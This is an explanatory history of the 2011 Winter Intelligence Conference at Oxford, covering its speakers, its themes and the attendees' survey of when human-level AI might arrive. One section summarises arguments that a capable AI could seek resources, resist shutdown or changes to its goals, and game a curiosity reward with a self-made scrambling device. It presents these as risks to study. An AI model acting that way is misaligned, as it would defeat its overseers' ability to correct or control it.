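# The Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011 at Oxford

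## What was the 2011 conference, and why did the Future of Humanity Institute hold it?

The Winter Intelligence Conference was an academic meeting on the nature and future of intelligence, held in Oxford from Friday 14 to Monday 17 January 2011. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted it. FHI was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 to 2024, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Participants met at two of the university's colleges, St Catherine's and Jesus. FHI's listing described a long weekend of discussion across philosophy, cognitive science (the study of how minds perceive, learn and reason) and machine intelligence, open to students as well as experts. FHI set participants three questions: what binds our experiences together, what forms intelligence can take, and how to create collective or artificial intelligence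 that works.

Only part of the last question concerns AI, and nothing in the listing concerns danger. The 2011 programme did include risk, but within a much wider discussion of what intelligence is. FHI made the safety of advanced AI one of its signature topics later.

The size of the meeting is known only indirectly, from an informal poll that FHI ran on the third day. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) counted 35 completed forms and put the response rate at about 41%, which implies about 85 people. Fewer than half of the respondents gave computing, AI or robotics as their main field. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The others came from business or from other academic fields, including literature, neuroscience, physics and sustainable development.

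It is unclear who planned the conference. FHI's listing names no organisers, and neither does the history of the institute that Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, wrote when it closed. By contrast, Vincent Müller names the academic and administrative organisers of FHI's next AI conference, held in December 2012, in his editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. One possible lead for 2011 is Eric Mandelbaum, who joined FHI in June 2010 as a postdoctoral fellow working between cognitive science and philosophy, according to a secondary chronology, the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. His interests match the part of the programme that had least to do with computers, but connecting him with the planning would be a guess.

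### How much of the conference was about AI

People close to the event described it differently within a few months. The Oxford Martin School, the part of the university that funded FHI, reported that spring in its *Newsletter* (2011) on an interdisciplinary conference on "new kinds of intelligence", without mentioning risk. The school didn't name the conference, but the date and subject fit. In April, Sandberg, posting on his blog as Anders3 (2011), wrote in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that the conference had been about intelligence, "and in particular the future of machine intelligence". He and Bostrom called it a conference on machine intelligence in the poll report.

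The best evidence of how much attention each subject received is a passage from the conference report, which a reader quoted on the discussion forum LessWrong under the heading *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*. The passage begins with talks on how groups can be intelligent, why high cognitive ability seems to benefit society more than the person who has it, and what theoretical computer science might add to ideas about creativity and consciousness. It then turns to "the session on the future of machine intelligence". According to the report, most of that session dealt with the state of machine perception and learning, the role of a body in intelligence, and very large data sets. At the end, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, discussed the foresight needed to steer towards safe and beneficial AI.

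Sandberg (2024) wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the conference was FHI's first to focus explicitly on AI. His blog post of April 2011 had already singled out machine intelligence, so hindsight doesn't fully explain that description. But an author looking for the origins of FHI's AI work would naturally remember the AI sessions best, and the listing and the conference report both point to a broader event. The accounts are consistent if AI was the largest single theme of a conference on intelligence, and AI risk a smaller theme within it.

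### The ideas, and the machines of the time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks, rather than one built for a single task. According to the organisers' announcement of a later Oxford conference, PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, the founders of the field wanted to build thinking machines with human-like intelligence. This proved so difficult that for some decades most researchers worked instead on "narrow AI", systems that show intelligence on specific, tightly constrained problems. By around 2010, a growing minority wanted to return to the original goal.

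Superintelligence goes further than AGI: it means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest. AGI might lead to it through self-improvement, since a machine that could do everything people do could also do AI research and so make itself or its successors more capable.

Besides programming such a machine, engineers could conceivably create one through whole brain emulation, or uploading, in which they would scan a particular brain in great detail and run the copy as software. They would need to know which features of nerve tissue matter and how to reproduce them, but they would not, at least in principle, need to understand how the whole brain produces a mind. Emulation appeared on the poll form as a serious candidate for the first human-level machine, alongside designs inspired by biology and designs that took nothing from it.

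An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A catastrophe that people survived would therefore count if it permanently ended their chance of building a flourishing civilisation. FHI also used a looser category, global catastrophic risk, for anything that could seriously threaten human well-being across the world. This could include a severe pandemic or an economic collapse that came nowhere near causing human extinction.

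The machines of January 2011 were far from all this. Everyone was waiting for mid-February, when IBM's question-answering computer Watson would play the champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson won, but the conference participants had thought this far from certain. Researchers were making progress on recognising patterns in images and other data, and Moshe Looks of Google told the conference that large amounts of data alone might produce a statistical kind of intelligence unlike anything in the AI tradition. No system of the time could move between unrelated tasks as a person does. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as advancing quickly, and FHI was somewhat unusual in thinking that it might transform the world before very long.

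### FHI before the conference

FHI began in 2005 as a three-year project. The futurist and philanthropist James Martin funded it through the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. FHI was part of both that school and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom named three lines of work at the opening event, without listing AI separately: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and methods for thinking about very large questions.

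FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of improving human capacities. FHI and its neighbour, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, took on cognitive enhancement, or the use of drugs, genetic selection, training or other means to improve memory, attention and reasoning. Money helps to explain the choice. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director in these years, and Sandberg admits that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills and satisfy the university. He says ENHANCE met FHI's obligations to the funder while protecting FHI's work on questions it cared about more. FHI's early publications are therefore a poor guide to what its members were worried about.

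One of those worries was AI. In a 1997 paper, written before FHI existed, Bostrom estimated that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. In May 2007 FHI held a two-day workshop on whole brain emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom produced a technical roadmap from it the following year. By 2010 FHI was also publishing on how to control an advanced AI. Its list of technical reports, in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, includes Stuart Armstrong's "Utility indifference" from that year. The paper describes a way to make such a system safer by designing it to be indifferent to certain facts about the world.

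In public, though, FHI still treated AI as one danger among many, as its largest earlier conference shows. From 17 to 20 July 2008 it brought researchers to Oxford to discuss global catastrophic risks, a field it considered neglected. FHI's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* lists lectures on social collapse, insurance and ecological diversity. Yudkowsky spoke there too, but one of his lectures, "Rationally Considering the End of the World", was among the general introductions. An accompanying book, with chapters by twenty-six experts, covered a similar range of subjects. FHI's record of the workshop that followed the conference lists general artificial intelligence near the end of the subjects discussed, after nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology.

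The 2011 conference was similar in some respects to the 2008 meeting. For the earlier meeting, FHI had chosen a subject that did not clearly belong to any academic discipline, invited people from several disciplines for a long weekend, and asked them to fill in an informal survey while they were there.

### The turn to AI

By 2010 the enhancement work was coming to an end. Sandberg gives two reasons. The first is that the academic debate had hardened, and participants still disagreed but rarely changed their positions. The second is that, although enhancement still interested scholars and the public, FHI thought its likely effects over the coming years were small compared with those of global catastrophes and AI. Sandberg himself continued to work on the ethics of neuroscience, so the change was one of emphasis.

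Meanwhile, Bostrom had started writing a book in 2009 about existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. He found that the dangers of superintelligent systems, particularly ones able to improve themselves, went deeper than he had expected. The chapter grew into a long research project and finally a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which appeared in 2014.

Sandberg judges that the conference coincided with the start of FHI's pivot towards AI as a primary research topic. He attended it, and he knew the institute from the inside for almost its whole life. But he was writing thirteen years later, as the institute closed, and he warns in his preamble that the history is neither unbiased nor complete. His chronological chapter says AI safety became a major focus around 2010, while a later chapter says AI had been a major focus "since the earliest days". The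 most likely explanation is that FHI's members had long talked about AI and occasionally published on it, but it only started to become the institute's main business around 2010. The secondary chronology also places the change in 2011, but it draws heavily on FHI's own reports, so it adds little independent support.

Even if Sandberg is right about the date, the conference coincided with the turn to AI and looks more like an early product of it than its cause. A four-day international conference takes more than a week to arrange, and Bostrom's chapter had been growing since 2009.

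FHI's listing for the conference gives questions but no reasons for holding it, and Sandberg does not spell the reasons out. His account of how the institute worked suggests one. FHI looked for important subjects that universities were overlooking, tried to show that research on them could make progress, and then tried to persuade people in other fields to take them up. It usually did so through conferences and workshops, such as those on brain emulation in 2007 and catastrophic risk in 2008. AI risk was such a subject in 2011, with few academics working on it and little standing among the people who built AI systems. A conference on intelligence in general gave those people, along with philosophers and cognitive scientists, a reason to attend even if they were not already worried about AI risk. This is an inference from FHI's habits, and no statement of intent from the organisers directly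 supports it.

The clearest sign of what was on Bostrom's mind is that FHI circulated an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence* among those attending. Sandberg cites the institute's own conference page for this, but does not describe how long the draft was, how closely it resembled the published book, or what its readers thought of it. The draft's circulation does show that Bostrom had the argument on paper by January 2011, three years before publication, and was ready to show it to an audience that included people trying to build the kind of machines it discussed.

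## Who spoke, and what did they argue?

Nine speakers appear in the surviving record. The conference report covers eight of them, mostly in a sentence each. The ninth is Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London AI company DeepMind. Sandberg's history of FHI includes a photograph of Hassabis and a link to a recording of his talk. The list is probably incomplete, since four days leave room for many more than nine talks. FHI's listing, *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, names no speakers.

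| Speaker | Background | Subject on record |
|---|---|---|
| Bryce Huebner | Philosopher, Georgetown University | What makes a group intelligent |
| Garett Jones | Economist, George Mason University | Who benefits from high cognitive ability |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Computer scientist, IDSIA, Switzerland | Theoretical computer science, creativity and consciousness |
| Matthew Blaschko | Computer vision researcher | Machine perception and learning |
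| Ben Kuipers | Roboticist, University of Michigan | Machine perception and learning |
| Moshe Looks | Google | Intelligence from very large data sets |
| Demis Hassabis | Neuroscientist, DeepMind | No written description |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, FHI | Steering towards safe and beneficial AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Writer and researcher on AI risk | Steering towards safe and beneficial AI |

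FHI filmed the talks. Later in January 2011, members of the forum LessWrong said they were looking forward to the videos in comments under *Eliezer to speak in Oxford 8pm Jan 25th*, and FHI had released them by July. One reader then asked whether abstracts existed, having found only a couple of paragraphs in the conference report. No abstracts or transcripts have turned up since. The recordings are easy to confuse with those of FHI's December 2012 conference, which had the same name. Some of the later videos first appeared online with the wrong year, according to a comment under *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*.

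The speakers' publications from about 2008 to 2012 are the best written guide to their arguments. They show the speakers' views at the time, but not which ideas they presented in Oxford.

### Groups that think and groups that cooperate

According to the conference report, Huebner argued that a group needs a certain internal architecture, as well as enough people, to form a collective intelligence. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, for example, the average may be very accurate, but whoever collects the guesses does the averaging, and the crowd learns nothing. In a ship's navigation team, by contrast, one sailor takes a bearing, another records it and a third plots it on the chart. Each needs information in a particular form from the one before, and together they work out the ship's position, which none of them does alone.

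Huebner developed this view over several years. In *Macrocognition* (2014), the summary of a later talk, he distinguishes a person who thinks with outside help from a group that thinks as a whole, which people tend to confuse. Someone who plans a journey using a website and advice from friends is still the one doing the planning, but sometimes the group itself does it. Huebner thinks the argument for collective minds becomes stronger if philosophers give up the bolder claim that a person's mind literally extends into their tools. His book on the subject, according to organism.earth's *Bryce Huebner*, allows for many kinds of collective mind, some closer to those of honeybees and others closer to those of ordinary humans.

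In *MacroCognition in Humans and Insects*, Huebner accepts the objection that, for many animals, talk of a group mind adds nothing to a good description of the individuals. He argues that as the members of a group become less closely related, they cooperate less, and what the group does becomes easier to explain by looking at individuals. He makes an exception for humans, who think and act together even with people they are not related to.

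Jones approached cooperation through economics, addressing the paradox that higher cognitive ability seems to benefit a person's society more than it benefits the person. Part of the evidence is a correlation of 0.8 between a country's average IQ and the logarithm of its output per head, which Jones and his co-author Joel Schneider found in work quoted on Econlib, an economics website. They associated one extra point of national average IQ with about 6% more output per person in the long run. Wage studies generally find a much smaller gain from a point of one's own IQ, so something other than individual productivity would have to account for the rest.

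Researchers have often criticised the data on national IQ, and wealth could be a cause of higher scores rather than a result, since richer countries can afford better schooling and nutrition. Jones's proposed explanation, that intelligence helps people cooperate, is easier to test because economists can observe cooperation in the laboratory.

They usually do so with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players each get 1 point instead of 3.

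Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that a player's partner will cooperate until betrayed and then defect for good. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *p*) points on average. Betraying at once earns 5 points now and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. The players have to recognize that the game may continue and give later rounds enough weight, but they don't have to care about each other.

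Jones had no laboratory when he began this work. He later explained on Econlib that he had a library and a research assistant, so he collected every prisoner's dilemma study he could find. *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017) puts the total at 36 studies of repeated games among American college students, conducted between 1959 and 2003. For each one, Jones looked up the school's average score on the SAT, a standard admissions test, and noted other features, such as whether the school was private and whether the experimenters paid the students in cash. He published the result in 2008. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their school's average score, and those at the best schools cooperated about 15% more than typical college students.

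Jones suggested two mechanisms that fit the mathematics of the repeated game. He argued that people with higher IQs tend to be more patient, so they give more weight to the rewards of long-term cooperation, and more perceptive, so they work out sooner what game they are playing.

One weakness of the 2008 study is that it used schools' average scores instead of the players' own. Students at selective colleges differ from other students in many ways, any of which might make them more cooperative. But evidence on individuals also links intelligence with cooperation. In 1999 Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger reported that pairs of twins with higher average IQs cooperated more often over 100 rounds, with a correlation of 0.31. After the conference, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared groups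 that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the more intelligent groups rose to almost full cooperation while the others declined.

In the same experiment, the difference between the groups disappeared when Proto and colleagues made another round less likely. Another study, *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, suggests that the difference may even reverse when there is only one round. Intelligence seems to make people better at recognising when cooperation benefits them, but that doesn't mean it makes them kinder. Jones's claim about societies can still hold, because much of economic life consists of repeated dealings.

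### Curiosity as compression

Schmidhuber's talk connected theoretical computer science with creativity and consciousness. He had already published a theory of this kind in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), which proposed that curiosity is a desire for data that one can learn to compress.

Compressing data means describing it more briefly without losing any of it, which requires finding a regularity. A hypothetical learner stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter way to store it. If the record takes up *C*₁ bits before the learner discovers a new regularity and *C*₂ bits afterwards, the learner's reward is *C*₁ − *C*₂.

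For example, the learner might study three strings of a thousand binary digits. The first comes from coin tosses, and the learner needs about a thousand bits to store it however long it studies, so the reward is zero. The second is all zeros. The learner can already store it in a few bits and has nothing left to discover, so the reward is again zero. The third looks random, but a simple rule generates it. The learner needs about a thousand bits at first but might need only fifty once it finds the rule, which earns it a reward of 950. It then loses interest because it has nothing more to learn from the string.

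Schmidhuber distinguishes his idea of surprise from Claude Shannon's in information theory. By Shannon's measure, less likely events carry more information, so a screen of random static carries as much information as a screen can. But people find static dull. In Schmidhuber's theory, beauty is how far a given observer can compress something, and interest is how fast that compression is improving, or "the steepness of the learning curve". Both depend on the observer, so a proof may bore a child who cannot follow it, fascinate a student who is beginning to, and bore an expert who has known it for years.

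Schmidhuber applied the principle to infants, pure mathematicians, artists and comedians, and to artificial systems he had been designing since 1990. He has also offered a related account of consciousness, in which an agent is present in everything it experiences and so can shorten its records by forming an internal symbol for itself. He treats self-awareness as a by-product of this. His account might explain why a machine would represent itself, but a critic could reply that it doesn't explain why having such a symbol should feel like anything.

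An advantage of the idea as a theory of exploration is that an engineer can build it. A robot with this reward would ignore both blank walls and static and seek out things it could learn. Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky had already disagreed in public about whether the reward would lead a very capable machine to do anything people value.

### Perception, bodies, data and brains

In the session on machine intelligence, Blaschko and Kuipers described the state of the art in machine perception and learning. Blaschko worked on computer vision, and in 2008 he and Christoph Lampert had published a method for training a computer to find an object in a photograph and draw a box around it, which was still difficult then. Kuipers worked on robots that learn from their own senses. A robot's sensors supply far more information than it can process, so in a 2008 paper, "Drinking from the firehose of experience",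 he proposed that it should follow a few selected parts of that information and build a coherent story from them.

Their talks led to a discussion of how having a body "enables and limits" the development of advanced AI. The report doesn't record who took which side, but there are familiar arguments for both. A robot that pushes a cup can observe what happens next, so its idea of a cup has some connection with actual cups. But a robot can learn only as fast as it can act in the physical world, and it can break down. A program that learns from stored data can work through millions of examples in the time a robot needs for a few.

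Looks talked about a statistical kind of intelligence that would draw on the enormous quantities of data becoming available from the internet, smart objects and the recordings people make of their lives. Researchers in the older AI tradition had instead tried to work out how to represent knowledge and reason with it, and then to program a machine accordingly. Looks knew the alternatives well, as he was active in the AGI field and that year edited *Artificial General Intelligence. Proceedings of the 4th International Conference* (2011) with Schmidhuber and Thorisson.

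His remark has proved largely right. The large language models of the 2020s begin by learning to predict the next piece of text in vast collections of writing, much of it from the internet. This teaches them grammar, facts and some ability to reason, without anyone programming these in directly. The systems now in use also needed new neural network designs, enormous computing power, and further training on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. So far, written text has mattered much more than data from smart objects.

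A recording of Hassabis's talk exists, but no written description of it does. Sandberg's caption places him at "the newly founded DeepMind". A seminar notice from UCL ELLIS (2014), a machine learning group at University College London, dates the company to 2011, though the usual date is 2010. Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and a video game designer before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He had explained his plans in public five months before the conference.

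In that interview, Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), Hassabis said that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint" for AGI. He meant the brain's algorithms, not its cells or chemistry. Machines were getting better at recognising what was in an image, but there was no good method for them to learn abstract ideas from that, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He planned to use brain scans and single-cell recordings to find out how the brain does this, and then to write programs that did the same job on silicon, perhaps in a quite different way.

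This put him at odds with FHI's interest in whole brain emulation, since he wanted to understand how the brain works rather than copy it. He thought the copying approach was at least 50 years from producing AGI. In 2014, soon after Google bought DeepMind, the notice from UCL ELLIS described the company as combining neuroscience with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

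### Why a capable AI might not share human values

The conference report gives none of the reasoning behind Bostrom and Yudkowsky's discussion of foresight, but both were writing on the subject at the time. Eight days after the conference ended, Yudkowsky gave a public talk at Exeter College, whose title described AI that surpasses humans as "Predictably the Most Important Thing in the History of Ever". The student society that invited him wrote in *Audio from Eliezer's talk at the Oxford Transhumanists* that he explained why AI matters so much more than other technologies, and that regular readers of LessWrong would find little new. He may well have made similar points at the conference.

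Bostrom set out the first step of the two men's published argument in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". He defines intelligence as skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at planning and have no goal except calculating more digits of pi. Greater intelligence would make it better at calculating pi but would give it no reason to prefer something else.

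Bostrom then argues that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. The pi machine could calculate more digits with more computers and energy, and would calculate fewer if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal. It therefore has reasons to acquire resources, protect itself and resist changes to its aims, even though no one programmed it to be greedy or hostile. People would be in danger because they need some of the same resources and might try to intervene.

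Yudkowsky argued that choosing a better goal for a powerful machine is hard because human values have many parts, and a machine that pursues a goal to the limit can produce terrible results if the goal leaves some of them out. The AGI Conference lists his paper on this, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", for its 2011 meeting.

Yudkowsky's paper uses Schmidhuber's theory as an example. At a conference in 2009, Schmidhuber had recommended progress in compression as a goal for AI, expecting it to lead a machine to do science and create art. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could earn the reward much more easily. It could build a device that scrambles a long and very regular string of digits with a secret key, shows the machine the result, which looks like noise, and then reveals the key. The machine could then compress the noise into a trivial pattern, collect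 a huge reward, and start again with a new key, all without learning about the universe or creating art. Schmidhuber's formula may describe human curiosity quite well, since people have many other desires that keep it in check, but it causes trouble when it is a machine's only goal.

Foresight matters because a mistake of this kind might be hard to correct. An AI that could rewrite its own program would try to preserve whatever goals it had, including the wrong ones. Yudkowsky (2007) said he worked on the stability of goals in self-modifying AI, so that its builders would have some idea of what would happen. He complained that almost no one was paying serious attention to the problem.

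How much foresight people need depends on how fast such a machine would improve. If it went quickly from modest to overwhelming ability, its designers might get only one attempt. Yudkowsky defended this possibility in a June 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate. *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* covers part of the exchange. Hanson expected many competing organisations to make gradual progress, which would give society time to notice errors and respond. This disagreement matters more than the one about goals, because someone who accepts that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its values may still think that engineers will find and fix most bad goals while their machines are weak.

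Bostrom's first step shows only that a capable AI could have inhuman goals, not that it probably would. The claim that it would have them by default rests on how hard it is to specify human values. Language models have since learned a great deal about those values from text, which makes the task look somewhat easier than it did in 2011. But an AI could still have accurate information about human values without adopting them as its own goals, and Yudkowsky's argument was about its goals.

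Jones's evidence also bears on the question, although there is no sign that anyone in Oxford made the connection. More intelligent groups of students cooperated more with each other when they expected to need their partners again. This gives little reason to hope that a highly intelligent machine would cooperate with people once it no longer needed them, because its position would be closer to that of a player in the last round.

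Another speaker, Kuipers, judged the risk of intelligent robots taking over the world to be very small in his paper *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012). The creatures in his title are corporations, which are made by people but act as intelligent agents with interests of their own. Kuipers thought that society should work out how to make them behave responsibly. His example raises both Huebner's question about when a group has a mind and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's about how to control an artificial one. Unlike the AI that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind, though, corporations depend on human employees at every step.

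## What did the participants expect of machine intelligence?

The speakers' views are recorded mainly in their publications. The best record of the audience's views is the poll that FHI ran on Sunday 16 January. Participants answered eight questions anonymously on paper, and Sandberg and Bostrom published the results that spring, based on the 35 completed forms.

Most of the questions concerned human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Sandberg and Bostrom defined on the form as "one that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks". They included tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills, so a machine that excelled at physics but lacked social skills would not qualify.

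### When HLMI might arrive

Each participant estimated the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

| Chance of HLMI | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

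The last column leaves out anyone who answered "never". Two people's answers implied that HLMI was impossible, and three more thought it more likely than not but never gave it a 90% chance.

The median of 2050 means that about half the group put their even-odds year at 2050 or earlier. There was little consensus, as the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and for the 90% question the middle half spanned a century and a half. The medians are unevenly spaced, with 22 years between the first and second and 100 between the second and third. This is what one would expect from people who thought AI research might well succeed within a few decades but took seriously the chance that an obstacle would delay it for generations.

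The first quartile for the 10% question was 2020. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, mistakenly gives it as 2015, which was the earliest answer, in its later summary, *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*.

### How it might arrive

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how closely the first HLMI would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected whole brain emulation and 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology. The other 12 expected something completely artificial and very unlike a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom said the result was statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

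A chi-square test, the usual check for such a question, shows why. If the group had no overall preference, each option would attract about 10.67 of the 32 people. The test takes the difference between the actual and expected number for each option, squares it, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the results:

(8 − 10.67)²/10.67 + (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 + (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 ≈ 1.0

With three options, a total of 1.0 gives a p-value of about 0.61, meaning that if people had no preference, about 61% of polls this size would come out at least this uneven by chance. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a real difference. But 32 answers are too few to rule out a fairly strong preference, since even a split of 5, 11 and 16 would have narrowly missed that threshold.

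When asked who would build HLMI first, participants assigned most of the probability to industry, academia, and the military or government, with no statistically significant difference among the three. They thought small independent groups and open-source projects were less likely. A few made their own suggestions, including the finance industry and a narrow AI project that produced HLMI by accident.

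FHI got the most varied answers when it asked for a milestone after which participants would expect HLMI within five years. Nine of the 24 written answers mentioned an animal. Some named machine intelligence at the level of a mouse, rat or ape, and others named a working emulation of a dog's or monkey's brain. This makes sense for anyone who expected emulation to come first, since going from a monkey's brain to a human one would mostly take more scanning and computing power.

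Other participants proposed a machine with the intelligence of a seven- or eight-year-old, one that could win an Oxford Union-style debate, and a human-level AI researcher. One person listed several milestones, including "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians". Another thought the milestone had already passed, because otherwise nobody would have funded a discussion of the subject.

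### Very good or very bad

Participants assigned probabilities to five possible long-run consequences of human-level machine intelligence and the machines that might follow it, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". As a group, they gave more weight to the two extremes than to the middle.

Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, so the pattern was not simply a split between optimists and pessimists. Someone might, for example, give 40% to an extremely good outcome, 30% to an extremely bad one and 10% to each of the others. This fits the argument Bostrom and Yudkowsky were making at the time, that a middling result is hard to imagine if a machine will be powerful enough to transform the world and its goals are uncertain. One participant observed that the two extremes might coexist, with enormous benefits and an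 extraordinary need for control.

Sandberg and Bostrom then looked for correlations between the answers. The form produced 17 variables: three dates, six types of developer, five outcomes, and one each for likeness to the brain, prior knowledge and the chances of IBM's Watson. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 tests of unrelated variables gives a false positive, so comparing this many variables will produce some correlations by chance.

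The Bonferroni correction guards against false alarms by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Sandberg and Bostrom counted 120 pairs of variables, which would produce about six false alarms at a threshold of 0.05, giving a corrected threshold of 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. They should have counted 136 pairs (17 × 16/2), because they had 17 variables and 120 is the figure for 16. The correct threshold is slightly stricter, but correlations as strong as the ones they reported would still pass it with about 30 complete replies.

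Three correlations remained. People with later 10% dates gave more weight to a neutral outcome (0.8), as did people who expected an unusual type of developer (0.66). Those who thought an open-source project more likely to get there first gave more weight to an extremely good outcome (0.64). It would be unwise to conclude much from these correlations, because in a group of 35, one or two people with unusual answers can create a high correlation. At least one person's 10% date was 50 years later than the third quartile.

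### How far to trust the answers

Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results with "a large grain of salt". The group was small and self-selected, and the questionnaire was simple. Some participants had also come in visiting groups whose members presumably shared similar views, which would make their answers less informative than those of the same number of strangers.

Respondents considered themselves well informed, averaging 3.75 on a five-point scale of how much they had thought about these issues before the conference, where 4 meant a minor research focus or sustained study. AI Impacts argues that people who choose to attend a conference on AI and its effects probably expect AI sooner than equally expert people who don't. The breadth of the programme would have weakened this effect, since some people may have come for group minds or the economics of IQ. AI Impacts also suggests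 that the 41% response rate limited the bias from missing replies. That seems too optimistic, since about 50 people did not reply and their views are unknown.

Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between philosophers, AI and robotics researchers, other computer scientists, and everyone else. They compared the groups' views on who would build HLMI, what it would be like and how it would turn out, but their list of comparisons doesn't mention the predicted dates for HLMI. With only six or eight people in some groups, they could have detected only very large differences.

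Only one question, whether Watson would beat the *Jeopardy!* champions, could be checked within weeks. The median participant gave Watson a 64.5% chance, and individual answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Philosophers were the most sceptical, with a median of 50%. One person confused a training match with the real one and believed that Watson had already won. Watson won in February, as most participants had thought likely, but a single contest can't show whether their confidence was justified. A good forecaster who gives many events a 64.5% chance should see more than a third of them fail to happen.

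Sandberg, blogging as Anders3, said that the poll "doesn't prove anything in particular". He thought it fitted earlier surveys, but suggested that people who answer this kind of survey tend to have similar mental models. If he was right, agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because their respondents may share the same assumptions.

### Other surveys of the time

One of those earlier surveys took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC, for people trying to build AGI. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most of the 21 experts surveyed expected human-level AI within the coming decades. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. The respondents gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil,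 doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence.

The respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other three, but they disagreed about the order of those three. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a popular summary, quotes one expert who thought that Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities and imitate human failings to pass for a person. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some respondents asked which version of the Turing test to consider, and the surveyors steered them towards an hour's conversation because chatbots might get through five minutes by trickery.

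After the 2011 poll, Bostrom ran a larger online survey with Vincent Müller in 2012–13. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports 170 replies from about 550 people in four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom also used the abbreviation HLMI, but for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

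| Respondents | Milestone | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | Turing test | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Nobel-quality science | 21 | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| 2011 conference | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts, 2012 | Most professions | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | Most professions | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
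| All four groups, 2012–13 | Most professions | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The 2011 participants gave the latest 10% and 90% dates in the table and tied for the latest 50% date. Part of the reason must be that their definition was stricter. A machine that did most jobs as well as an average worker would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but it might fail the 2011 test if it lacked scientific creativity. The mix of people probably mattered too, since the 2011 conference attracted many who were not trying to build AGI. The most-cited authors also chose 2050 for even odds, although their milestone was easier, but their 90% date was 80 years earlier than that of the 2011 participants. The 2011 poll was unusual mainly because its respondents gave so much probability to very long delays.

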